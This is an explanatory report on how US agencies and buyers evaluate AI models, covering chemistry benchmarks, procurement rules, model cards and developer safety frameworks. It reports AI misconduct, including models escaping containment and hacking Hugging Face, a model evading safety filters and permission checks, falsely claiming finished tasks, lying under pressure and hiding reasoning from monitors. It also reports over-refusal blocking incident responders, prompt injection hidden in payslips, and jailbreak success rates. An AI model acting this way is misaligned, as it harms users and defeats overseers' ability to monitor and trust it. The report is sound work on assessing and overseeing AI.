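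The models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Sehwag said she had expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. That is a fair criticism of the models' judgement, but a low refusal rate on these questions isn't necessarily a failure. The benchmark uses questions that honest chemists ask, so a model that refused them all would look very safe but be useless to a chemistry student.

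Scale AI leaves the policy decision to government. An agency that regulates chemicals could reasonably use DualChem to decide which models deserve a more expensive trial with people. But it couldn't use a score of 67% to conclude that a model was too dangerous to buy, or a score of 40% to conclude that it was safe.

### When anyone can download the model

Some developers release a model's weights openly, so anyone can download and run it. The developer's filters, account checks and monitoring don't cover these copies because they are part of its own service. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but users can weaken or remove that training by fine-tuning. Anyone with the right hardware can then use the model without safeguards, and the developer can't retrieve the copies if it later discovers a danger.

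For an open model, an assessor should measure uplift with the safeguards removed. Hong and colleagues' trial came close to this, since the participants used models without the companies' safety filters. The refusal rate of the model as released still helps predict how it will respond to people who don't modify it.

Developers can argue that a new model adds little to what people can already download. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a coding model, which scored 78.1% on the biology questions in the WMDP benchmark, with three similarly capable open models, which scored between 83.2% and 86.4%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Reflection's new model, Beam, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically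 significant.

These comparisons are fair for a single release, because p₀ should include every tool that people already have, but they can hide a gradual rise in risk. If each of ten releases raised a novice's chance of success by one percentage point over the one before, every developer could accurately report a small added risk, even though the ten together had raised the chance by ten points. An assessor can catch this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI.

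### When safeguards stop the defenders

Safeguards can also increase harm by hindering people who are trying to prevent it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's network in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attack, which meant submitting large amounts of the attackers' real commands and code. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that the American providers' guardrails blocked these requests. Hugging Face complained that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", and turned to GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

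Even an accurate filter can stop more defenders than attackers if defenders are much more common. Suppose 1,000 people submit attack code to a chatbot, and 10 are attackers while the rest are defenders. A filter that stops 90% of attackers and only 5% of defenders would block 9 attackers and about 50 defenders. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 9 would have done, how much the 50 would have prevented, and whether either group can easily switch to an open model.

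A provider can reduce the harm that refusals do to defenders by checking who its users are and giving known defenders more freedom. It can also train the model to distinguish between tasks. *CyberDualEval* doesn't set a single correct refusal rate, because organisations differ in how cautious they want to be. But at every level of caution, it requires a model to help analyse a flaw and to refuse to exploit it. A model that met this standard might have been able to help Hugging Face.

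The benefits agency could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the vendor's filter rejects forged payslips, the agency's fraud investigators can't use the agent to study them. The vendor could turn the filter off for their accounts, but then a dishonest investigator, or anyone who stole an investigator's password, could use the agent to improve a forgery.

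## What does the US government ask about a model before it is bought or released?

The benefits agency doesn't have to rely on the vendor for everything. FedRAMP covers host security, and other federal rules partly cover the remaining questions. Agencies must test some AI systems before using them, vendors must supply documents before a sale, and developers can show the government their strongest models before release. The table sorts these checks.

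| Check | Question it asks | Who answers | Who verifies the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget office's rules on using AI | Will this system do this job acceptably? (capability and propensity) | The agency that will use it | A reviewer in the same agency |
| Budget office's rules on unbiased AI | Does the model tend to be truthful and neutral? (propensity) | The vendor, in documents | The agency reads the documents but needn't test the model |
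| GSA's contract clause | Is government data protected, and has the model become less reliable? (host security and propensity) | The contractor | The government may run tests but doesn't have to |
| Executive Order 14409 | Is the model unusually good at hacking? (capability) | The director of the National Security Agency, if the developer takes part | Nobody outside the government |

### Testing by the agency itself

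The most demanding rules for the benefits agent come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Its director, Russell Vought, issued them in April 2025 in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which requires precautions for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it helps decide who gets government benefits or detects benefit fraud.

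Having a caseworker approve each payment doesn't exempt the agency, because a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight. An official could still argue that the agent only fetches records and the caseworker makes the decision, but would have to do so in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

Before deploying a high-impact system, the agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use. If the agency can't examine the model directly, it can send questions to the service and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and have it report the results. The second method is weaker because the vendor could report only its best attempts.

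The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop the system checks the assessment for gaps, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Once the agent is in use, the agency must keep monitoring it and, where appropriate, let claimants appeal to a person. If the agency can't meet the requirements, it must stop using the system.

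OMB's rule comes closer than any other federal rule to checking how the agent will behave when the agency uses it. But it sets no minimum number of trials and no passing score, so an agency could comply whether it tests 20 payslips or 3,000.

Vought's April memo also requires reassessment after a "significant modification", such as an update that makes earlier evaluations misleading. A switch from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 could well qualify. But the agency may have to repeat its tests to learn whether the old results are misleading, and under FedRAMP's rules it may receive notice of the switch only after it has happened.

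An agency has two ways around the requirements. Its chief AI officer can waive one if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots are also exempt if the officer certifies them, though the agency must still follow the practices where practicable. The agent could therefore handle some real claims before the agency had finished testing it.

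### Documents about bias

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", both of which concern how a model tends to behave. The first, truth-seeking, means that a model answers factual questions accurately and admits uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means that it doesn't slant its answers to suit a dogma and that its developer hasn't deliberately built in partisan judgements.

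OMB explained in December how agencies should apply the principles. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells them to request four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which lists appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card
- tutorials or other guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

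None of these has to include a test for bias. Developers often put benchmark scores in their cards, but the memo doesn't specify which scores or how much detail a card needs.

An agency that wants more can ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests and the methods behind them. One such method uses paired prompts on political topics. For example, a tester might ask for one speech in favour of a tax rise and another against it, then check whether the model argues both sides equally well. The agency can also ask about the model's standing instructions, its filters, any training done abroad and any changes made to satisfy foreign regulators. The rules don't require the agency to run its own tests, so the vendor describes the model's behaviour and probably supplies any test results the agency sees.

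Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy criticises this arrangement in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), arguing that the government can't leave testing to the companies that benefit from the results. She notes that xAI's updated model card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias". She also objects that agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", when most large developers already had contracts. According to Hickok, an earlier OMB memo on buying AI, Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), requires independent evaluation, but the December memo doesn't mention it.

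Agencies have practical reasons to rely on documents. They often buy models through resellers, who can supply only what the developer gives them, and they must test high-impact systems themselves whatever the vendor's documents contain. Hickok's criticism therefore applies most strongly to general chat assistants, which many officials use for work that isn't high-impact and whose bias nobody has to measure.

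She is less convincing when she argues that language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual, because a tester can count a model's wrong answers without knowing how the model works.

An agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation of the principles, but someone has to discover the violation first. Hickok complains that users' reports usually go only to the vendor. The December memo partly addresses this by requiring agencies to set up a process for their staff to report bad answers, though it doesn't provide one for the public.

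### A right to test, but no duty

At the end of September 2026, GSA issued a standard clause for government contracts to buy language models, effective 19 October. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes the clause's main aim as safeguarding government data, but part of the clause concerns how models behave.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a policy that requires the contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective. This wording replaced the June draft's ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most of its references to "unbiased AI principles". The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. It may also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas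 the June draft allowed suspension until the contractor had fixed the problem.

Under that draft, the government could test without warning and keep its benchmarks secret beforehand, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Secrecy is useful because a developer can't train a model on questions it hasn't seen. It also makes a bad result harder for the vendor to dispute. The clause allows the government to test but doesn't require it to. If no official does, the only assurance of truthfulness is the contractor's promise to make reasonable efforts.

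Contractors also have seven calendar days to notify the government of a material change to a model if the change materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. This adds to FedRAMP's change notices, which depend mainly on where data goes. The benefits agency might hear that a new model accuses more honest claimants of fraud, but only if the vendor had measured the increase and considered it material. The vendor wouldn't have to report a model that behaved just as well but had become much better at breaking into computers.

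Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft. Among their complaints was that it could exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA responded by exempting fully open models, whose code and training data are public, from some requirements about foreign control. Models with only their weights made public don't get this exemption. GSA also limited the subcontractor requirements to subcontractors that handle government data.

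Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most of the "unbiased AI principles" wording. She considered the requirement technically and contractually unworkable (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final clause a significant improvement, but thought an official could still use it to put political pressure on a vendor.

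Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Her objection is about measurement as well as politics, because two assessors could judge the same answer differently. If a claimant asks the benefits agent why a payment fell, and the agent mentions that Congress cut the budget, one assessor might record a helpful fact and another an ideological remark. Unless the government defines the term, a contractor can't know what its model has to avoid.

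### A classified test of hacking ability

The rules described so far apply when an agency buys or uses AI. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, concerns models that developers haven't released yet. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

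A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government can help choose those partners. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for new models.

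The "covered frontier model" label records only a model's hacking ability. A covered model can have excellent safeguards, and a model below the threshold can still deceive its users or help someone make a poison. "Not covered" means only that the NSA director hasn't judged the model to be exceptionally good at hacking, and that judgment depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's best performance.

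The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways a dangerous model could escape review. A major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order itself doesn't define "covered frontier model".

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is flawed, no outside expert is in a position to notice. The paper proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government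 officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP.

The order spreads the work more widely than this criticism suggests. The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security develop the benchmark together, and the NSA director must consult several officials. There is also good reason for secrecy, since publishing a set of hacking tasks could help attackers. But everyone consulted is inside the government, and consulting colleagues is a weaker check than letting someone else repeat the test.

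Liu's proposal would keep the secrecy and add that check. It would improve on FedRAMP's arrangement in one respect, because the company under assessment wouldn't pay the assessor. But the research centres would be less independent of the government, since they already work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

### The review of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a federal review before the new process was ready. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI announced that only a small group of partners approved by the Trump administration could use the model for now, about 20 according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI had agreed to the government's request but said such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default".

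OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, reports that the review went through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre was apparently using the initials CAISSI by October, when Scale AI published its DualChem chemistry benchmark. The commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director also took part in the review. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" during the talks.

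The public knows more about who attended the talks than about what anyone tested. According to Stan, the model's strengths in coding, biology and cybersecurity drew the government's attention. OpenAI concluded from its own assessment that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at carrying out attacks, and didn't cross the company's risk threshold. The news accounts of the government's review don't give its tasks, the number of attempts, a passing score or a description of the changes.

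The approval shows that senior officials stopped objecting to the release after some weeks of questions. They may have required strong evidence, but an outsider can't tell. The approval can't support a claim as specific as "this version failed all 3,000 attempts". Sol was also among the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face's network that July, and a test of hacking skill alone couldn't have shown whether it would.

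The review was voluntary in name, but OpenAI had reason to cooperate. Earlier in June, Anthropic had taken two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the government's action. He had read an analysis of research on Fable and found no risks that other public models didn't already pose. The government could have answered this argument about marginal risk by publishing a comparison of Fable with those models.

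### An evaluation with separate results

In September 2025, NIST's centre published a comparison of American models with three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with separate results for performance, security and political slant. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every performance benchmark, and the gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity.

In one security test, testers planted malicious instructions in material that agents had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. In another test, which used a common jailbreaking technique to get past the models' refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. On political questions, DeepSeek's models repeated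 four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

The benefits agency could weigh these results separately, which a single grade would not allow. Planted instructions are a serious danger for an agent that reads claimants' documents, because a fraudster could hide "approve this claim" in a payslip. The jailbreaking result matters more if the public can write to the agent, and the political result hardly matters for reading payslips.

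The evaluation has limits as a template for federal reviews. The Commerce Department promotes American industry, so it has an interest in showing that Chinese products are worse. It was also easier to publish criticism of a foreign company's models, which anyone could download, than publishing the results of confidential talks with OpenAI would be.

### What no federal body has to find out

None of these rules requires a federal body to check, before a model goes on sale, whether it would help someone make a biological weapon or how often it deceives its users. NIST's centre can test for these things if the developer cooperates. GAO tested chatbots' safeguards in April at a senator's request. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might consider whether to require testing before release for some models. Some states already place duties on developers.

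The benefits agency must test its own agent's performance before deployment, but no rule requires it to measure how much the agent would help a fraudster. Vought's April memo counts outputs that "lower the barrier" to intentional harm among the risks of AI. Yet the required practices don't include trying to get past the agent's safeguards or comparing how fraudsters do with and without its help.

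The offices also don't have to share what they learn with each other. Suppose the NSA director finds that the model inside the benefits agent is exceptionally good at breaking into computers. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it doesn't require anyone to tell the agencies that buy the model. The official who decides whether to connect the agent to the payment system might never hear about the finding.

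## What can a buyer rely on in a model card?

The benefits agency may never learn what the NSA director found, but under OMB's rules it should at least receive a model card. FedRAMP once used these cards to decide the order of its reviews. The model's developer writes the card and chooses most of its contents.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed the format after researchers found serious faults in products already in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made errors disproportionately often on darker-skinned women. Buyers were unlikely to know this because developers published very little about how well their models worked or for whom.

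Mitchell and colleagues wanted every released model to come with a one- or two-page record in nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions that might affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

### A short label for a particular use

One of Mitchell and colleagues' two sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its intended uses include adding cartoon smiles to pictures and describing photographs to blind people. The card also warns against using the model to judge emotions. Mitchell and colleagues borrowed the idea of including such warnings from the labels on food and toys.

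The sample card gives error rates by age and sex. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. An average error rate would have hidden this. Similarly, a benefits agent could read 98% of documents correctly overall but only 85% of those from self-employed claimants. This would happen if the self-employed sent a tenth of the documents and the agent read 99.4% of the rest correctly.

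Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors over discrimination against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black workers were men in its factories, so separate figures for sex and race would not have shown the problem.

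"Model Cards for Model Reporting" suggests using cards for models that help determine government benefits. A card of that kind for the vendor's agent would be very useful to the agency, but the vendor is more likely to send the card for the general-purpose model the agent is built on.

### From two pages to more than 200

The smile detector's card fits on one page. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 models from nine developers, lists OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Developers often call these longer documents system cards because they also cover filters and other protections around the model.

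Much of the growth comes from models now doing more things. A smile detector has one task, but people use a general-purpose model to write software, read contracts and ask for medical advice. Developers have also added tests for hacking, weapons knowledge and deception, partly to follow their own safety policies and newer laws.

Some of the original sections are now shorter. Anthropic refers readers to a separate policy that lists prohibited uses and sets requirements for high-risk ones. One paragraph of the card describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, other datasets and model-generated text. The card reports performance in several languages and results on the bias benchmark BBQ. It has no error rates for different groups of benefit claimants, and a card for a general-purpose model could hardly include them.

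### Four questions in one card

Suppose the vendor's agent runs on Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, a version with looser filters for vetted users. Fable is for general use and has extra filters for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The table shows how far the agency can answer its four questions from Anthropic's card.

| Question | Who ran the tests | Version and safeguards | What the agency would still need |
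|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Mostly Anthropic; METR, an outside evaluator, also assessed whether the model could automate AI research | Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1, depending on the test | Success rates on benefit claims, with the agency's own tools |
| Propensity | Mostly Anthropic, through automated audits and monitoring of internal use | Mythos 5.1 in the main audit | How often the agent reports checks it never made |
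| Misuse potential | Anthropic, with some outside testing of the safeguards | Mythos 5.1 for ordinary harmful requests; Fable 5.1 for attempts to get past its filters; a version without safeguards for influence campaigns | How much the agent would help someone commit benefit fraud |
| Host security | No chapter covers it | – | Evidence about the service that runs the model |

Anthropic reports that the new models beat their predecessors on most tests and match or exceed Fable 5 on coding benchmarks at about half the cost per task. Mythos 5.1 does slightly worse than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It declines fewer questions, so it gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones. This matters if the agency wants an agent that admits when it doesn't know a rule.

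The evidence on propensity is more useful to the agency than the other results. Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has finished a task, which is close to the fault the agency fears most. But it is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When instructed to say something it knows is false, it complies more often if it judges the harm to be low. If an agency told the agent to assure every claimant that staff had reviewed their documents, the agent might therefore do so even when no one had.

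While monitoring internal use, Anthropic also found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. An agent may produce many responses for each claim, so a buyer has to convert that figure to a rate per claim. With 100 responses per claim, a rate of 0.01% would affect about one claim in a hundred. The true rate could be much lower, and Anthropic's staff probably don't use the model the way caseworkers would.

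Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judges, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Fable 5.1's extra filters are meant to stop people getting such help. In ordinary tests of harmful requests, Mythos 5.1 gave bad answers to single messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. It did better on Anthropic's website, where the standing instructions include safety guidance. The vendor's agent would have different instructions, so the agency can't assume the same improvement.

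Anthropic does test whether the model obeys malicious instructions hidden in documents, but that test covers the model's behavior, not whether someone could break into the servers. OpenAI gives a little more detail about security in the Astra card, where it mentions introducing encryption and tighter access controls for saved copies of the model while preparing to use Astra internally.

### Numbers that don't belong together

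A buyer who wants a quick verdict will probably look for an overall score, and Anthropic's behaviour audit has one for misaligned behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, this category includes both deception and cooperation with users who want to do harm. Deception is mainly a matter of the model's propensities, while cooperation with harmful users bears on its potential for misuse. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Opus 5, another Claude model, and cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily. A buyer could reject Mythos 5.1 on that basis without noticing that it was less likely than earlier models to lie about finishing its work.

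A buyer also can't assume that percentages from different tests are comparable. In the Astra card, OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks without the filters it uses in its products, but tested protections for teenagers with those protections on. Another set of tests used conversations that earlier OpenAI models had handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid instructions in outside material, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. At that rate, about two in a thousand fraudsters who hid similar instructions in payslips might succeed, but more could if their attacks were better than OpenAI's.

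The standard of proof also varies. Anthropic gives a numerical limit for the behaviour it caught in monitoring, but describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment only in words, as "low rather than very low". In a test of political influence campaigns, the version without safeguards scored within the range for one of Anthropic's risk thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Those objections are reasonable, but they mean that a score in that range doesn't always count as crossing the threshold.

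Even the description of the tested model can be unclear. Anthropic says in its summary that Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" in biology and cybersecurity, but says in its notes on testing that the model has none. It promises to identify the tested configuration throughout, but a buyer would also need to know which filters were running. These details can also be wrong. Two days after publishing an earlier card, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had to change "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

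A buyer can sometimes fairly apply one version's results to another. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it expected the model to be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because the underlying model was the same. That argument is good for the weights but weaker for the whole system, because some of Fable 5's safeguards pass requests to a different model, whose behaviour the buyer also has to consider.

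Comparing developers is harder still. In the first days of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) found that the companies often tested different things. Even when they used the same benchmark, the version, tools or settings could differ.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclosed about their leading models. It used 100 indicators, each worth one point, on topics ranging from training data to how people use the model. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgements and settled the rest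 by discussion.

The average score was about 41. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. The table groups some of the results by the question they help to answer.

| Question | What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Results of capability tests, published with the model | 12 |
| Capability | Code and prompts that let others repeat those tests | 2 |
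| Capability | How far the training data overlapped with the test questions | 0 |
| Propensity and misuse potential | Results of risk tests, published with the model | 4 |
| Propensity and misuse potential | Code and prompts that let others repeat those tests | 1 |
| Misuse potential, and partly propensity | Tests of whether the model's safety measures work | 3 |
| Host security | Measures against theft of the weights | 8 |

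A buyer will find plenty of evidence of what a model can do, but rarely enough detail to check it. Wan and colleagues think companies publish capability results because good results help sales, whereas publishing risks could expose them to lawsuits. The index doesn't separate a model's own propensity for harm from its potential for misuse, because it groups intentional harms, unintentional harms and limitations under "risks".

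The average fell from 58 in 2024, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the indicators changed between the two editions. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, so much of the fall could come from harder indicators. Some of it, though, reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025.

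Scores on the index also depend on effort, because companies could dispute their first scores or supply more information. This raised the average by almost ten points. The index counts disclosures wherever they appear, so a company may score well with a model card that contains little. A high score shows that a company was open about its model, but it doesn't show that the model was good. The scores cover models from around May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which both companies have since replaced.

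### The agency is buying something else

Even a better card would describe a different system from the one the agency will use. The developer tested the model with its own instructions and tools, and the vendor will add others. A model that resists hidden instructions while browsing the web may not resist them in scanned payslips. The developer's model may also have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

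An honest developer with limited time will test the risks that worry it most, and benefit fraud is unlikely to be among them. If the model card reports no result for benefit fraud, the agency can't assume the risk is low and has to ask whether anyone tested for it.

Cards also go out of date. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5. In the Astra card, OpenAI says that its figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from the figures published at launch, so a model can evidently change while its name stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues anticipated this with their second sample card, for a model that detects toxic comments. The model's first version did poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth treated them much more fairly. A buyer who had one version of the model and the card for the other would have been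 badly misled about how it treated these comments.

All 13 companies in the transparency index publish a log of changes to their models, but six don't disclose how they number versions and retire old ones. The agency should get the exact model version in writing. It should also ask the vendor for a short card about the agent itself, with results for each kind of claimant. The vendor can't copy those results from the developer's card, so it would have to run some tests.

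### Informing buyers, and catching mistakes

In "Model Cards for Model Reporting", Mitchell and colleagues intended the card to be used alongside other checks, such as audits by outsiders and attempts to make the model fail, and not as a certificate. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who write it, and doubted that cards could soon be standardised well enough to prevent misleading ones.

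A card can be much better than no information. In November 2026, OpenAI published one for a model that detects images of child sexual abuse. Until then, online platforms had relied on a few such tools whose makers revealed very little about how well the detectors worked. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), who include Mitchell, argue in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that publishing test results helps people use the system well and improve it. This detector, like the smile detector, has a single purpose, so a buyer can get a more direct answer from its card than from Astra's.

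Srivastava and Sah's rule is that higher stakes call for more confidence, so how much a buyer can rely on a card also depends on the decision. The Fable 5.1 card might be enough to justify letting ten caseworkers draft internal memos with the model. It wouldn't be enough to justify letting the agent recommend payments, because a mistake would cost claimants much more. In that case, the agency could collect more evidence, add its own safeguards or postpone the decision.

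A developer's admissions about its model's faults are probably the safest part of a model card to rely on. Anthropic had no commercial reason to exaggerate when it reported that its model had become less honest under pressure. OpenAI had none either when it reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning. Comparisons between one developer's models are also fairly useful when the tests are the same, because many of the same flaws affect both results.

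Publishing a model card also lets outsiders notice things that a private report would have hidden. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model's card disclosed a safeguard that made the model less effective at helping people develop advanced language models. Unlike the filters for biology and hacking, users would not see this one. Someone posted the card on the forum Hacker News, and a reader picked out the passage within an hour, according to a copy of the discussion, *System Card*.

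Because the safeguard was concealed, anyone testing Fable 5 on such tasks would have mistaken the model's weak answers for a lack of ability. Two days after the release, Anthropic revised the card to describe a safeguard that passes these requests to one of its Opus models. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the revised card, says the safeguard was no longer different in kind from the model's other safeguards. The order of events doesn't prove that readers caused the change, but readers had to know about the safeguard to object to it.

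Developers also correct plainer errors. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April, and a day later it removed a quotation that had come from another model. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group. OpenAI took 19 days to correct Astra's scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench, which it had run with the wrong settings. A reader can spot a misattributed finding by comparing two documents, but an outsider usually has to repeat a test to find a wrong setting. Only two of the 13 companies in the transparency index had published the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests.

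## How do company frameworks and the laws built on them divide the questions?

Developers run many of the tests in their cards because their own safety frameworks require them. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which test results require which protections. Anthropic adopted one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 such frameworks. California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework, and the European Union's code of practice commits its signatories to write one.

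Each framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability. If tests show that a model has reached one, the developer must guard the weights more closely and add stronger safeguards against misuse. The developer needs to do both because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then meet its High standard for security and, before release, its High standard for safeguards against misuse.

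The answer to the capability question therefore determines how strictly the company handles host security and misuse potential. This saves effort, since the benefits agency's letter-sorting model doesn't need strict safeguards. But if testers underestimate a model's capabilities, the company's protections in both areas will be weaker.

### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and was still the current version on its website on 2 December. The latest published version of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change the framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April.

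*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that update, reports that the company added a stricter security level and a set of lower thresholds, and now treats misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) together with AI research. ConductAtlas' third-party summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, reports that an internal body must approve a documented safety case before the company can release a model broadly.

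| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Helping to make known chemical or biological weapons; replacing the rare experts needed for new ones; having enough access and cunning to commit serious sabotage; automating AI research | High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research; lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas |
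| Security for weights | Keep or improve existing protections; a higher standard recommended to the whole industry | A list of required practices at High; no standard written for Critical | Graded levels, including the new "Security Level 2+" |
| Test of safeguards | Attempts by staff, outsiders and automated systems to get past the filters | A report on each route to severe harm and how well the safeguards block it | A safety case |
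| Harmful propensities | Evidence in regular risk reports | Safeguards against a misaligned model, mainly at the High level for hacking | Handled together with AI research |
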